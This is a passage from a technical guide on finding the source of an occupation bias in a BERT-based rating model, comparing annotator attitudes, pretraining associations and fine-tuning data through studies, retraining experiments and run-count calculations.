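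Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test assumes there is a gap large enough to matter unless the data rule it out. Before collecting data, the tester chooses the smallest gap that would matter, say 0.05. The tester then runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a gap of −0.05 or lower and one to rule out a gap of 0.05 or higher. Both must succeed, which is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −0.05 and 0.05. A larger experiment with a gap of −0.01 and a 90% interval from −0.03 to 0.01 would pass.

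The limit should depend on the model's gap. If the model marks lawyers down by 0.25, readers with a gap smaller than 0.05 could directly account for less than a fifth of the model's gap. Training might amplify a small prejudice, so this would not completely rule out the readers as the source.

### Asking readers about their attitudes

A survey of readers' beliefs can show whether those with the lowest opinion of a group label texts about it differently from other readers. In the best-known example, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black messages as less toxic and text in African American English as more toxic.

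Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, studied eight groups: women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, communists, liberals, African Americans and gay people. They used the stereotype content model, a social psychology theory that describes stereotypes by how warm and how competent people think a group is. In their first study, 857 American adults rated a typical member of each group on scales from 1 to 8. Warmth was the average of the ratings for friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness, and competence was the rating for intelligence alone. The participants then decided which of 56 social media posts were hate speech. The researchers had chosen seven posts per group from those on which earlier annotators disagreed.

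For each extra point of competence that participants gave a group, they applied 3% more hate speech labels to posts about it. This effect is small, since a move from 1 to 8 on the scale would predict only about 23% more labels. Warmth had no significant effect. The researchers also fitted a Rasch model, which estimates each person's tendency to apply the label and each post's tendency to receive it. It similarly showed that people were more inclined to see hate speech against groups they considered competent.

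Participants also seemed to disagree more with others about groups they considered less competent, with each extra point of perceived competence lowering the odds of disagreement by about 25%. This result needs checking because the paper's formula for an individual's disagreement counts the people who gave the same answer, which would make it a measure of agreement. The formula may be a misprint, but if the researchers used it as printed, the direction of the result is reversed.

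This study is good evidence that individual readers' attitudes are related to their labels. It can't show that the attitudes caused the labels, since nobody assigned attitudes at random. For the lawyer example, the tester could ask readers how conscientious a typical lawyer is and add their answers to the mixed model. The survey should come after the rating task, or on another day, so that it doesn't draw attention to lawyers.

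### From attitudes to labels to a classifier

The second study by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 posts from the social network Gab that 18 trained research assistants had labelled. The researchers measured stereotypes with GloVe, an older, non-contextual type of embedding, instead of surveying these annotators. A group's competence score was the average cosine similarity between its name and 192 words about competence, and its warmth score used 184 words about warmth.

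The annotators disagreed less about posts that mentioned groups with higher scores on either scale. They were also less likely to label posts about "competent" groups as hate speech. The coefficient of −7.77 means that a rise of 0.1 in the competence score reduced the odds of the label by about 54%. In the first study, by contrast, people applied the label more often to posts about groups they considered competent.

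Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues offer two explanations. The annotators' training and backgrounds may have made them more alert to attacks on commonly targeted groups. Alternatively, Gab posts about those groups may really be more hateful, since the corpus, unlike the 56 posts in the first study, was not balanced between groups. If the second explanation is right, the pattern comes from the texts, and an audit without matched texts cannot rule that out.

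Disagreement between annotators also makes the labels less reliable. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.23 for the corpus, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A measure that allows for the rarity of hate speech gives 0.67. Because the score depends so much on the measure, a tester should keep each annotator's labels and not just the majority vote.

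In the third study, the researchers trained three classifiers on the majority labels: fine-tuned BERT, fine-tuned RoBERTa, and a support vector machine, a simpler classifier that used weighted word counts and no pretrained embeddings. The researchers trained each one 100 times on a random 80% of the posts and tested it on the rest. The table shows how errors changed with a group's stereotype scores from GloVe. A negative number means fewer errors for groups with higher scores, and an asterisk marks p < 0.05.

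| Type of error and stereotype score | BERT | RoBERTa | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, by warmth | −0.09* | −0.04* | −0.05* |
| False alarms, by competence | −0.23* | −0.15* | −0.09* |
| Missed hate speech, by warmth | −0.04* | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Missed hate speech, by competence | −0.10* | 0.05* | −0.09* |

All three classifiers raised more false alarms about groups that GloVe placed further from words for warmth and competence. The statistical significance is probably overstated, because each post appeared in about 20 of the 100 test sets and the repeated predictions are not independent. The classifiers were also not very accurate, with F1 scores (a measure that balances false alarms against missed cases) of 48% for both BERT and RoBERTa and 35% for word counts.

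The last column is the most useful for finding the source of a bias. The word-count classifier had no pretraining, so its pattern of false alarms must come from the labelled posts. The competence coefficient is more than twice as large for BERT, which would be consistent with pretraining adding to the effect. But the classifiers also differ in design and accuracy, so the difference between their coefficients does not measure how much pretraining contributed.

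The three studies do not link the annotators' beliefs to the classifier's errors, because the people surveyed in the first study did not label the corpus, and nobody surveyed the people who did. Using GloVe to measure stereotypes makes the source of the errors harder to identify, because GloVe and BERT were both trained on Wikipedia. The researchers therefore call the stereotypes they measured in the second and third studies "normative", meaning those found in a society's language. To establish the link for lawyers, a tester would have to survey the readers whose ratings trained the model.

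### What the public thinks of lawyers

When the original readers can't be contacted, surveys of the public give a rough idea of what those readers may have believed. In *Gaining Trust as Well as Respect in Communicating to Motivated Audiences about Science Topics*, Fiske and Dupree (2014) found that Americans saw lawyers as competent but cold. Gallup regularly asks Americans to rate the honesty and ethics of different occupations, and lawyers usually score far below nurses.

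Neither result is about conscientiousness. A cold or dishonest lawyer can still be thorough and punctual, and people who consider lawyers highly competent might even expect them to be. So these surveys make a low rating for honesty or kindness plausible, but they do not predict that readers would call lawyers careless.

A public survey that finds the same stereotype as the model also cannot show whether the model learned it from the readers or from BERT, because the people who wrote BERT's training text were members of the public too. A survey is more useful when its results differ from the model's. If the public considered lawyers unusually conscientious, a model that rated them low on conscientiousness would be less likely to have learned this from ordinary readers.

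### Cases where models and people differ

A model can respond to an occupation very differently from people. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) compared people with two text generators, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The human data came from a 2019 study by Cao and colleagues. In one experiment, 604 people read that a man and a woman had each done something typical of a butcher (such as carving up a pig), a firefighter or a construction worker. They then rated someone who said the man was more likely to have that job. The ratings, for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence, were averaged into a score from 1 (most negative) to 7.

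| Source of ratings | Butcher | Firefighter | Construction worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.48 | 3.54 | 3.82 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.06 | 2.39 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.85 | 2.50 | 3.58 |

The occupation had no significant effect on people's responses (H = 5.30, p = 0.071 on a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares groups by rank). It had a highly significant effect on both models' responses, with H = 415.87 for Claude and 145.48 for GPT-4o. The effect differed between the models, as Claude was harshest in the butcher case and GPT-4o in the firefighter case.

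The H values exaggerate the contrast between people and models. Repeated answers from one model vary much less than answers from different people, so even a modest difference between occupations becomes highly statistically significant. In rating points, the gap between the highest and lowest occupation was 0.34 for people, 1.33 for Claude and 1.08 for GPT-4o. The models' gaps were therefore three to four times as large as the gap for people, while their H values were 27 to 78 times as large.

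The human results also do not show that occupation makes no difference. From the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between butcher and construction worker runs from about 0.02 to 0.66 points, before correcting for multiple comparisons. Vitali and Banaji report a corrected p-value of 0.042 for this pair, but their p-values match one-sided tests, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. In a separate experiment with the same scale, the average rating was only 2.28 when the occupation was doctor. The results suggest only that people distinguished little between these three occupations. People were also rating someone who made a guess about gender, so the ratings do not measure opinions of butchers.

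Lee (2026), in *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, tested blame more directly. Six text generators each judged a dispute about a dog and a cat 200 times. Lee then made the dog's owner a prosecutor and the other party a police officer. Three models blamed the dog's owner significantly less often after the change: Llama 3.3 went from 128 runs to 7, GPT-5.6 Terra from 177 to 146, and Qwen3 from 200 to 183. The other three changed little. Because Lee added both occupations at once, the results cannot show whether the drop came from calling the dog's owner a prosecutor or the other party a police officer.

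In another of Lee's cases, two people with the same eye injury blamed each other. All six models treated them equally until Lee described one as a surgeon and the other as a painter. Three models then blamed the painter in 146 to 193 of 200 runs. Lee suggests that a swinging paintbrush made an accident more plausible. If so, the models used the occupation as evidence about the event, and human readers might do the same. Lee recruited no human participants, so neither case shows a difference between models and people.

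*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) describes a robbery case in which a legal text generator gave the verdict "robbery" when the victim was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but not when the victim was a programmer or a volunteer. The victim's occupation should not matter to that verdict. One case cannot show how often occupation changes the verdict.

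Models and people can be compared on gender using posts from the same Reddit forum. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,270 posts in four versions each, with a man or a woman as the author and as the other person in the conflict. Four text generators judged every version. Changing one person's gender changed 5.2% to 19.1% of verdicts, and 64% to 73% of those changes favoured women.

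The researchers fitted a mixed model with a random term for each post. Making the author a woman reduced the odds of blaming the author by 9% to 52%, depending on the text generator. Making the other person a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. Because most posts had a clear verdict, these large changes in odds can mean small changes in probability. For example, if a post has a 1% chance of a verdict against the author, multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises the chance to about 8.5%. Across all the comparisons, changes in favour of women exceeded changes against them by 1.7% to 5.2% of verdicts.

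This result and the finding by Betti and colleagues don't show that the models are biased where people are not. The interval for human readers, from −10 to 16 points, easily includes an effect as small as the models'. Betti and colleagues also did not test the gender of the other person, which had the larger effect on the models. To settle the question, people would have to judge the rewritten posts from Sharma and colleagues.

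All the models in these comparisons generate text, unlike BERT. Developers had also trained most of them to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, and that training could add or remove a reaction to an occupation. The studies are a good reason to test readers and models on the same sentences, but they are weak evidence about the size or direction of a gap in a rating model built on BERT.

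### Evidence that embeddings reflect human attitudes

Other research has found that embeddings and people often agree. Much of it uses the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words or pictures when two categories share a response key. People who associate flowers with pleasant things sort faster when the two share a key. WEAT copies this design but measures cosine similarity instead of reaction time. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan found in 2017 that older embeddings reproduced many of the associations psychologists had measured in people.

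Even if embeddings agree with people on average, they may not measure the attitudes of a particular group of readers. Van Loon and colleagues found a weak link between local tweets and residents' implicit bias, and it mostly disappeared once they controlled for name frequency. The moral direction in SBERT matched people's answers much more closely, but probably partly because the contrasts were easy.

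Watson, Beekhuizen and Stevenson (2023), in *What Social Attitudes about Gender Does BERT Encode?*, compared BERT's predictions of gendered and gender-neutral words with the choices people made in two earlier experiments. Some of the same factors affected both, but not always to the same degree. BERT's predictions were closest to the choices of participants with moderate to conservative views on gender. So even when BERT reflects human attitudes, they may differ from those of the readers who rated the texts, for example if most of those readers were progressive.

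If BERT and the readers both associate lawyers with carelessness, the tester cannot tell from this agreement which of them the rating model learned from. Occupations on which they disagree are more informative. With several dozen occupations, the tester can measure the rating model's gap, the readers' gap and BERT's association score for each, and fit

model's gap = a + b × readers' gap + c × BERT's score

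The coefficients b and c show how closely the model follows each source when the other is held constant. If the two sources agree on nearly every occupation, the estimates of b and c will be too uncertain to use. Suppose instead that BERT associates surveyors and librarians with carelessness, while readers consider both conscientious. If a rating model marks both down and the label audit finds no low ratings for texts about them, the model is more likely to have learned this from BERT than from the readers' beliefs.

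## Retraining with one source changed at a time

Comparing a model's gap with its possible sources can suggest where the gap came from. A stronger test is to change one source, retrain the model with everything else fixed, and see whether the gap changes.

The tester should compare the altered model with one trained the same way on unaltered data, because training can change a model in ways unrelated to the alteration. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a text generator on prompts containing errors and another on the same prompts without errors. The original generator was a poor comparison because fine-tuning also had other effects, such as making the answers shorter. Likewise, a tester who alters the ratings should compare the resulting model with one trained on the real ratings, not with BERT before it was trained on any ratings.

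### Six possible changes

| Change | What remains mixed up |
|---|---|
| Swap the encoder | Pretraining text, size, design, vocabulary and chance |
| Start from random weights | Loss of the pretrained association and loss of accuracy |
| Shuffle the ratings | Every source, because the gap shrinks whatever its cause |
| Balance the ratings by occupation | Readers' prejudice and fair ratings of bad conduct |
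| Delete the texts about lawyers | The texts and their ratings |
| Swap the occupation words in the rated texts | Readers' prejudice and fair ratings of bad conduct |

Starting from random weights removes everything the encoder learned in pretraining, including most of its ability to process language. With only a few thousand rated texts, the new model may predict nearly the same rating for everything. Its gap would then be small even if the ratings were prejudiced. (Erasing only the information about occupation from the embeddings is less drastic.)

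Shuffling the ratings among the texts has a similar problem. No word then predicts the rating, so a well-trained model gives every text roughly the average rating, and the lawyer gap will be close to zero even if BERT caused the original one. Shuffling is still useful for finding out how large a gap can arise by chance.

To balance the ratings, the tester can raise the lawyer texts' ratings until their average matches the other texts' average. This works if the readers were prejudiced. But if they were fair and the lawyers in the texts really did behave worse, raising the ratings by 0.20 would teach the model to rate a lawyer 0.20 higher than an architect for the same conduct.

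Swapping occupation words avoids that error. The tester includes every lawyer text twice, once with "lawyer" and once with "architect", and gives both copies the same rating. The occupation word then no longer predicts the rating in those texts, although words such as "court" and "client" still can.

None of these changes separates the readers' prejudice from the lawyers' conduct. To do so, the tester could recruit new readers and randomly assign half to see the texts with "the person" in place of the occupation. Two models, one trained on each half's ratings, would use the same texts and encoder, so a difference in the gap would have to come from how readers respond to the occupation, or from chance.

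### Film reviews

The most direct attempt to separate BERT's contribution from the task data's concerns gender. Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, trained classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. They made a male and a female version of each test review by changing its gendered words. The classifiers scored each version from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the bias is the male version's score minus the female version's.

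The researchers fine-tuned seven encoders: DistilBERT, which is a smaller BERT, and two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They used three lists of gendered words, with 5, 17 and 341 pairs. From each encoder, they trained one classifier on the original reviews and two more for each word list, one on reviews without the gendered words and one on a balanced set with a male and a female version of every review. This makes 49 classifiers. The paper reports 63 because it counts each classifier trained on the original reviews once per word list.

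Of the 63 results, 57 showed a highly significant bias, 41 in favour of the male versions and 16 in favour of the female ones. Jentzsch and Turan found that removing or balancing the gendered words had no considerable effect, but they saw clear differences between encoders. They concluded that the bias more likely came from the pretrained models than from the reviews.

The table gives the results for the longest word list, in thousandths of the scale. The signed bias is an average in which preferences for male and female versions cancel out. The absolute bias drops the signs before averaging. Both averages leave out reviews whose score did not change.

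| Encoder | Signed: original | Signed: removed | Signed: balanced | Absolute: original | Absolute: removed | Absolute: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| BERT, smaller | 3.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| BERT, larger | 0.9 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 8.2 | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
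| ALBERT, smaller | −2.3 | 0.9 | −1.4 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| ALBERT, larger | 13.7 | −3.2 | 3.4 | 17.2 | 11.4 | 10.1 |

These biases are tiny. The smaller BERT's signed bias on the original reviews is 0.0035, about 1/70 of the invented lawyer gap of 0.25. Jentzsch and Turan acknowledge that the high statistical significance is probably due to the large number of reviews.

Balancing also reduced bias more than their conclusion suggests. For the smaller BERT and the smaller RoBERTa, it brought the signed bias close to zero with all three word lists. Across all encoders and lists, the average size of the signed bias fell from 0.0031 to 0.0011. Much of this fall comes from the larger ALBERT, but without it the average still fell from 0.0017 to 0.0011. Removing the words had no such consistent effect, perhaps because training without a word like "she" gives a model no evidence that the word should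 not affect the score.

The absolute bias hardly changed in most encoders, but it may measure something other than gender bias, because replacing any word in a review can move the score slightly up or down. A useful control would be to swap ungendered words, such as "film" and "movie", and measure the absolute change.

Classifiers built on different encoders behaved differently, but this is weak evidence about pretraining text because the encoders also differ in size and design, and some were worse at the task. Across the 63 results, accuracy and absolute bias had a correlation of −0.48, so less accurate classifiers tended to have larger biases. On the original reviews, the smaller ALBERT was right only 69.3% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the smaller BERT. The smaller ALBERT's large absolute bias may come from poor training on the reviews.

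Chance is another possible explanation. Jentzsch and Turan report one classifier per condition, with no repeats from different random starts. They retrained 21 conditions with other batch sizes and saw no sign that batch size had an effect. With the pronoun list, the larger BERT went from favouring female versions by 0.0016 to favouring male versions by 0.0046 when they removed the pronouns from its training data. Without repeats, it is unclear whether removing the pronouns caused this reversal.

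Removing the listed words did not remove gender from the reviews either, because actors' names and film genres still carry information about it. The longest list also contains words such as "god", "count" and "beard", and replacing these can make a sentence odd, which may change its score for reasons unrelated to gender. So the study is good evidence that deleting gendered words from the task data does not reliably remove a bias, but it does not show how much of the bias came from pretraining.

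### Politicians' names

In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion, attributing a Polish model's political bias mainly to its annotators. As in the lawyer example, the model predicts reader ratings. Twenty psychology students had rated the emotions in 10,000 social media texts, with five raters per text. The researchers fine-tuned a Polish version of RoBERTa on these ratings. Its predictions of a text's positivity had a correlation of 0.87 with the students' ratings.

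Plisiecki and colleagues then gave the model the names of 24 well-known politicians, first alone and then in neutral and political sentences. On a scale from 0 to 100, the names alone scored between 42.3 and 56.6. After allowing for gender, politicians from the four opposition groups scored on average 3 to 6 points higher than those from the ruling coalition. They estimate that adding a politician's surname can change a text's score by up to 6 points.

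To find the source, they deleted the 459 training texts that mentioned any of these politicians, about 6% of the training set, and trained a second model with the same settings. The table shows the share of the variation in scores that party and gender explained. The calculation covers 22 politicians because the other two never appeared in the training texts.

| Test text | Original model | After deletion |
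|---|---|---|
| Name alone | 66.5% | 42.1% |
| Neutral sentences | 52.0% | 22.4% |
| Political sentences | 66.2% | 10.4% |

The fall is larger than it looks, because with 22 politicians even five random predictors would explain about 24% on average. After the deletion, party and gender explained no more than chance would in either kind of sentence. For names alone, some association may remain, but it was no longer significant (p = 0.076). The advantage of the largest opposition group, Koalicja Obywatelska, fell from 5.8 points to 1.6. The results for gender are unreliable throughout because only two of the politicians were women.

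This is fairly strong evidence that the deleted material contributed to the bias, but not that the annotators' politics did, because deleting a text removes both its wording and its rating. If tweets about the ruling coalition were angrier than tweets about the opposition, even fair annotators would have rated them lower, and the model could have learned the same pattern.

Plisiecki and colleagues reject this explanation because the average rating of the texts mentioning a politician did not account for the model's scores. But the annotators supplied those ratings, so if they had marked down texts about the ruling coalition, the averages should have reflected that too. The argument therefore counts as much against the researchers' own explanation as against the alternative. The averages may be too noisy to support either explanation, since the median politician appeared in only 8.5 texts.

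The survey of annotators does not settle the question, because it contained no question about parties and was anonymous, so nobody could match the answers to the ratings. Fifteen of the 20 annotators answered two questions, five months after the rating work. All 15 agreed that gay and lesbian people should be free to live as they choose, 13 of them definitely. They split evenly on whether the government should reduce income differences, with five agreeing, five disagreeing and five neutral. If socially progressive views had shaped the ratings, the left-wing party should have scored well above the far-right one. But the far-right party scored 6.2 points above the ruling coalition, and the left-wing party only 3.0 points above it. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have disliked the government more than any ideology.

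The study also did not test how much of the bias came from the encoder. Both models started from the same Polish RoBERTa, which the researchers acknowledge may already have contained associations with these politicians. The bias that remained for names alone could have come from the encoder or from texts that stayed in the training set, such as those about Lech Kaczyński, the late president and twin brother of the ruling party's leader. The team had tried a second Polish encoder while looking for the most accurate model, and testing it on the same names would have given a first estimate of how much the encoder mattered.

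The paper reports one model before the deletion and one after, so some of the difference between them may have come from chance in training. Deleting 459 random texts instead would be a further control.

### Planted biases

Researchers who plant a bias in pretraining know where it started. The clearest experiments use images. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in a large collection and pretrained an image model on it. They then trained the model for new tasks using pictures without squares. When they added a square to the test pictures, the model made more mistakes than one pretrained on clean pictures. The effect appeared when they froze the encoder and, to a lesser extent, when they retrained all the layers.

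They explain the effect with a simple linear model. Each training step changes the weights only in directions that occur in the training inputs, so a feature that never occurs there keeps its old weight. Something similar could happen in a rating model whose training texts never mention lawyers, because training on the ratings would do little to change how the word "lawyer" affects the model's predictions.

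Salman and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by adding squares at random to pictures of every class in the new training data. This removed the bias when they retrained all the layers, but not when they froze the encoder. They also used random weights as a control for a bias they had not planted. Models pretrained on ImageNet, a standard picture collection, reacted to a yellow circle resembling a tennis ball even after training on a task without tennis balls, while models trained on that task from random weights did not.

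In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) measured how easily new data can correct a pretrained bias. They pretrained one model to recognise gender in photos of celebrities and three others to recognise hats, fringes or chubbiness. They then retrained all the layers of each model to recognise 11 other attributes, using 1,024 photos. The gender model was more biased than the others on four attributes, including earrings and bags under the eyes, and no more biased on the other seven. The pretrained bias mattered more when there were few photos, when the attribute was harder to see than gender, and when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the new data.

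Small changes to the new data had large effects. In one experiment, when women made up 20% of the people labelled as having bags under their eyes, the difference between women and men in the false positive rate was −0.46. Raising the women's share to 30% reduced the difference to −0.27 without lowering overall accuracy. Raising it to 40% reduced the difference to −0.05 but slightly lowered accuracy.

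In a retraining experiment, balancing the ratings may remove a lawyer gap that the ratings did not cause, because balanced data can overwrite an association from pretraining. Likewise, balancing the film reviews reduced the signed bias but did not show that the reviews were its source. Deleting the lawyer texts is more informative about the source of the gap, because it adds no evidence against the pretrained association. If the gap disappears after the deletion, BERT alone was probably not enough to produce it.

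The pattern in the photo results suggests that BERT's associations will matter most when developers freeze the encoder or have few rated texts about the occupation, though the exact numbers may not hold for texts.

### Changing only the text the encoder has read

A tester can also leave the ratings alone and change the unlabelled text. Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, gave five pretrained models one round of further training on 4,354 articles from a single news source. The models were trained to restore missing or corrupted text, with no human ratings. To measure stereotypes, the researchers collected each model's most probable completions of sentences such as "Why are academics so ___?" and looked up the emotions that people associate with those words.

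The completions changed quickly, sometimes after only about 1,000 articles. Training RoBERTa on the *New Yorker* added "unreliable" and "inept" to its words for police officers, while training it on Fox News added "polite" and "loyal". Training on the *Guardian* produced completions with more negative emotion towards academics than training on Fox News did.

So an encoder's associations with an occupation can change without any reader ratings. This matters for systems like SuspectGuilt, whose encoder had extra pretraining on unlabelled crime stories. If such a model gave lawyers lower scores, the tester should also train a version without the extra stories. But Choenni and colleagues picked examples they found interesting, and they warn against drawing firm conclusions about particular newspapers. They also did not test whether the changes affected a model trained on ratings.

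Changing the original pretraining text takes more computing time. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, cut this from over 500 hours of graphics-processor time to about 30 by pretraining a BERT-like model on a corpus of about 100 million words. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed, which enlarged the corpus by about 59%. To separate the effect of balancing gender from the effect of repeating text, they pretrained another model on a corpus enlarged by the same number of randomly duplicated sentences. The reversed copies clearly reduced the bias, while the random duplicates reduced it only a little.

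A tester could do the same with occupations by adding a copy of every sentence about a lawyer or an architect, with the two words swapped. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a related method that swaps the gender of pronouns in pretraining documents that mention particular professions. Results from a small model may not hold for BERT, but Trhlik and colleagues found that six standard ways of reducing bias changed the bias and performance of their small model and BERT in very similar ways.

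### Chance in pretraining

Even two encoders pretrained on identical text can differ in bias. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained the smaller BERT 25 times on the same books and Wikipedia articles, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the text. They froze each encoder and trained five small models on top of it to identify which person a pronoun refers to. Across 60 occupations, they calculated how strongly each model's bias toward male or female pronouns correlated with the share of women in the workforce.

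This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining run, while accuracy stayed close to 62.6%. Training the small models accounted for some of the variation, but a large part came from pretraining. Swapping one of these encoders for another could therefore change the measured bias a lot for reasons unrelated to pretraining text, size or design.

*Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) compared pretraining runs with different random seeds and found that their bias scores for individual professions also varied, with a correlation of only about 0.60. One copy of an encoder may associate "lawyer" with carelessness while another, pretrained on the same text, does not.

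Fine-tuning the same model on the same data can produce different fairness results. In *Your fairness may vary* (2021), changing only the random seed for fine-tuning a large version of DeBERTa moved a measure of unequal error rates between groups from 0.11 to 0.30. Accuracy stayed between 79% and 80%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) cites earlier work in which the data split also had a notable effect on measured fairness.

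Sellam and colleagues used the 25 encoders to test a remedy. They trained each encoder further on text with randomly swapped pronouns and compared it with its original version. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). Comparing each encoder with itself made the effect easier to detect because it removed much of the variation between encoders.

They also pretrained 25 new encoders entirely on the swapped text. The average correlation was 0.064 lower than after the shorter treatment, but these encoders had no matching encoders to be paired with, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.132). When the analysis ignored the uncertainty from having only 60 occupations, p fell to 0.005. Training more encoders, like adding readers or sentences, cannot make up for having few occupations.

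### Changing the encoder and the ratings together

Changing one source at a time shows its effect only under one setting of the others. A two-by-two experiment trains all four combinations of two encoders and two sets of labels. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used the same design with two text generators, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two collections of instructions and answers, training each combination three times. They call the method cross-tuning because each generator is also trained on the collection normally used with the other.

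They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as choosing differently when someone describes a treatment by its survival rate instead of its death rate. Models that shared a pretrained generator had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared instructions. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well a grouping separates the models, grouping by generator scored 0.104, grouping by instructions 0.028, and a random grouping 0.014.

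The order is clear, but 0.104 is still weak separation. The generators also differ in size and design, so the result does not isolate the effect of pretraining text. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, which may have biased the result towards pretraining. However, they found the same pattern in fully fine-tuned versions of two other generators, Llama 2 and Mistral. The largest obstacle to applying the result to lawyers is that general instructions contain little about most cognitive biases, whereas a model can learn directly from reader ratings that lawyers score low.

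In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B, a generative model newer than BERT, on requests such as choosing a random butterfly. After pretraining, the model had a strong preference that survived rewording in 9.8% of cases, and fine-tuning raised this only to 10.8%. Preferences that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 25.0%. Choosing a butterfly is very different from judging a person, but if ratings of occupations behave similarly, a lawyer gap that appears in every sentence frame is more likely to come from pretraining than one that appears in a single frame.

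#### A worked example

Suppose a tester trains the rating model with each encoder, A and B, on both real ratings and ratings balanced by occupation. The table gives invented values for the lawyer gap in each case, on a 100-point scale.

| | Real ratings | Balanced ratings | Effect of the real ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | −8 | −6 | −2 |
| Encoder B | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Difference between encoders | −5 | −5 | |

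Using encoder A instead of B widens the gap by 5 points with either set of ratings. Using the real ratings instead of the balanced ones widens it by 2 points with either encoder. A gap of −1 remains even with encoder B and balanced ratings. These add up to the full gap of −8 with encoder A and the real ratings.

The −5 is only a difference between two encoders. If both had learned the same prejudice from Wikipedia, it would cancel out in the comparison and could be part of the remaining −1. That −1 could also come from other words in the rated texts or from the test sentences. If B favoured lawyers, some of the −5 would reflect B's bias rather than A's.

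The effects add up neatly here because the ratings matter equally with both encoders. Suppose the gaps were instead −8 and −2 for encoder A, and −2 and −1 for encoder B. The real ratings would then widen the gap by 6 points with A but by only 1 point with B. Statisticians call this an interaction, and its size is the difference between the two effects:

interaction = (−8 − (−2)) − (−2 − (−1)) = −6 − (−1) = −5

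In this case, how much of the gap comes from the encoder depends on which ratings are used for training. The difference between A and B is −6 with the real ratings and −1 with the balanced ones. Encoder A might represent lawyers very differently from other people without making them seem better or worse, and the head might then learn to use that difference when trained on the real ratings. This interaction would not be surprising, because a difference between embeddings affects the rating only if the head's weights respond to it.

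#### How many runs

Each number in the table should be an average over several training runs. The number of runs depends on how much the gap varies between them, which the tester can estimate from about five trial runs. Let s be the standard deviation of the gap between runs, and d the smallest effect worth detecting. For an 80% chance of finding an effect of the encoder or the ratings at the 5% significance level, the tester needs roughly

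runs per combination = 8 (s / d)²

If s is 2 points, detecting the 2-point effect of the ratings takes about 8 runs per combination, or 32 in total. For the 5-point difference between encoders, the formula gives only one or two runs per combination, but that is too few to estimate s well, so five is a sensible minimum. Detecting a 2-point interaction would take four times as many runs as the 2-point effect of the ratings, or 128 in total, because an interaction is a difference between two differences.

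Starting the real-ratings and balanced-ratings runs from the same random seed can reduce these numbers if it makes their gaps vary together. The tester can then subtract one gap from the other within each pair, as Sellam and colleagues did with their encoders.

If the tester repeats only the fine-tuning, the results support a conclusion about one downloaded copy of BERT. To draw a conclusion about BERT's pretraining in general, the tester can use the 25 public MultiBERTs, which come from independent pretraining runs. Training five rating models on each would give 125 gaps, but the five gaps from one encoder share a pretraining run, so the tester should average them and base the statistics on the 25 averages.

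## Tracing the association to the pretraining text and removing it from the embeddings

If the lawyer gap changes when the tester swaps the encoder, the encoder is a likely source. The swap does not show which pretraining texts created the association or where the network encodes it. The tester can search the pretraining text for passages that could have produced the association, or remove it from the finished embeddings and see whether the gap disappears.

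### Counting words in the pretraining text

The easiest method is to count how often two words share a sentence in the training text. In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, Tan and Celis (2019) did this for occupation words and male, female and gender-neutral pronouns in the training text of BERT and other models. A tester could count how often "lawyer" and each comparison occupation share a sentence with "careless" or "thorough".

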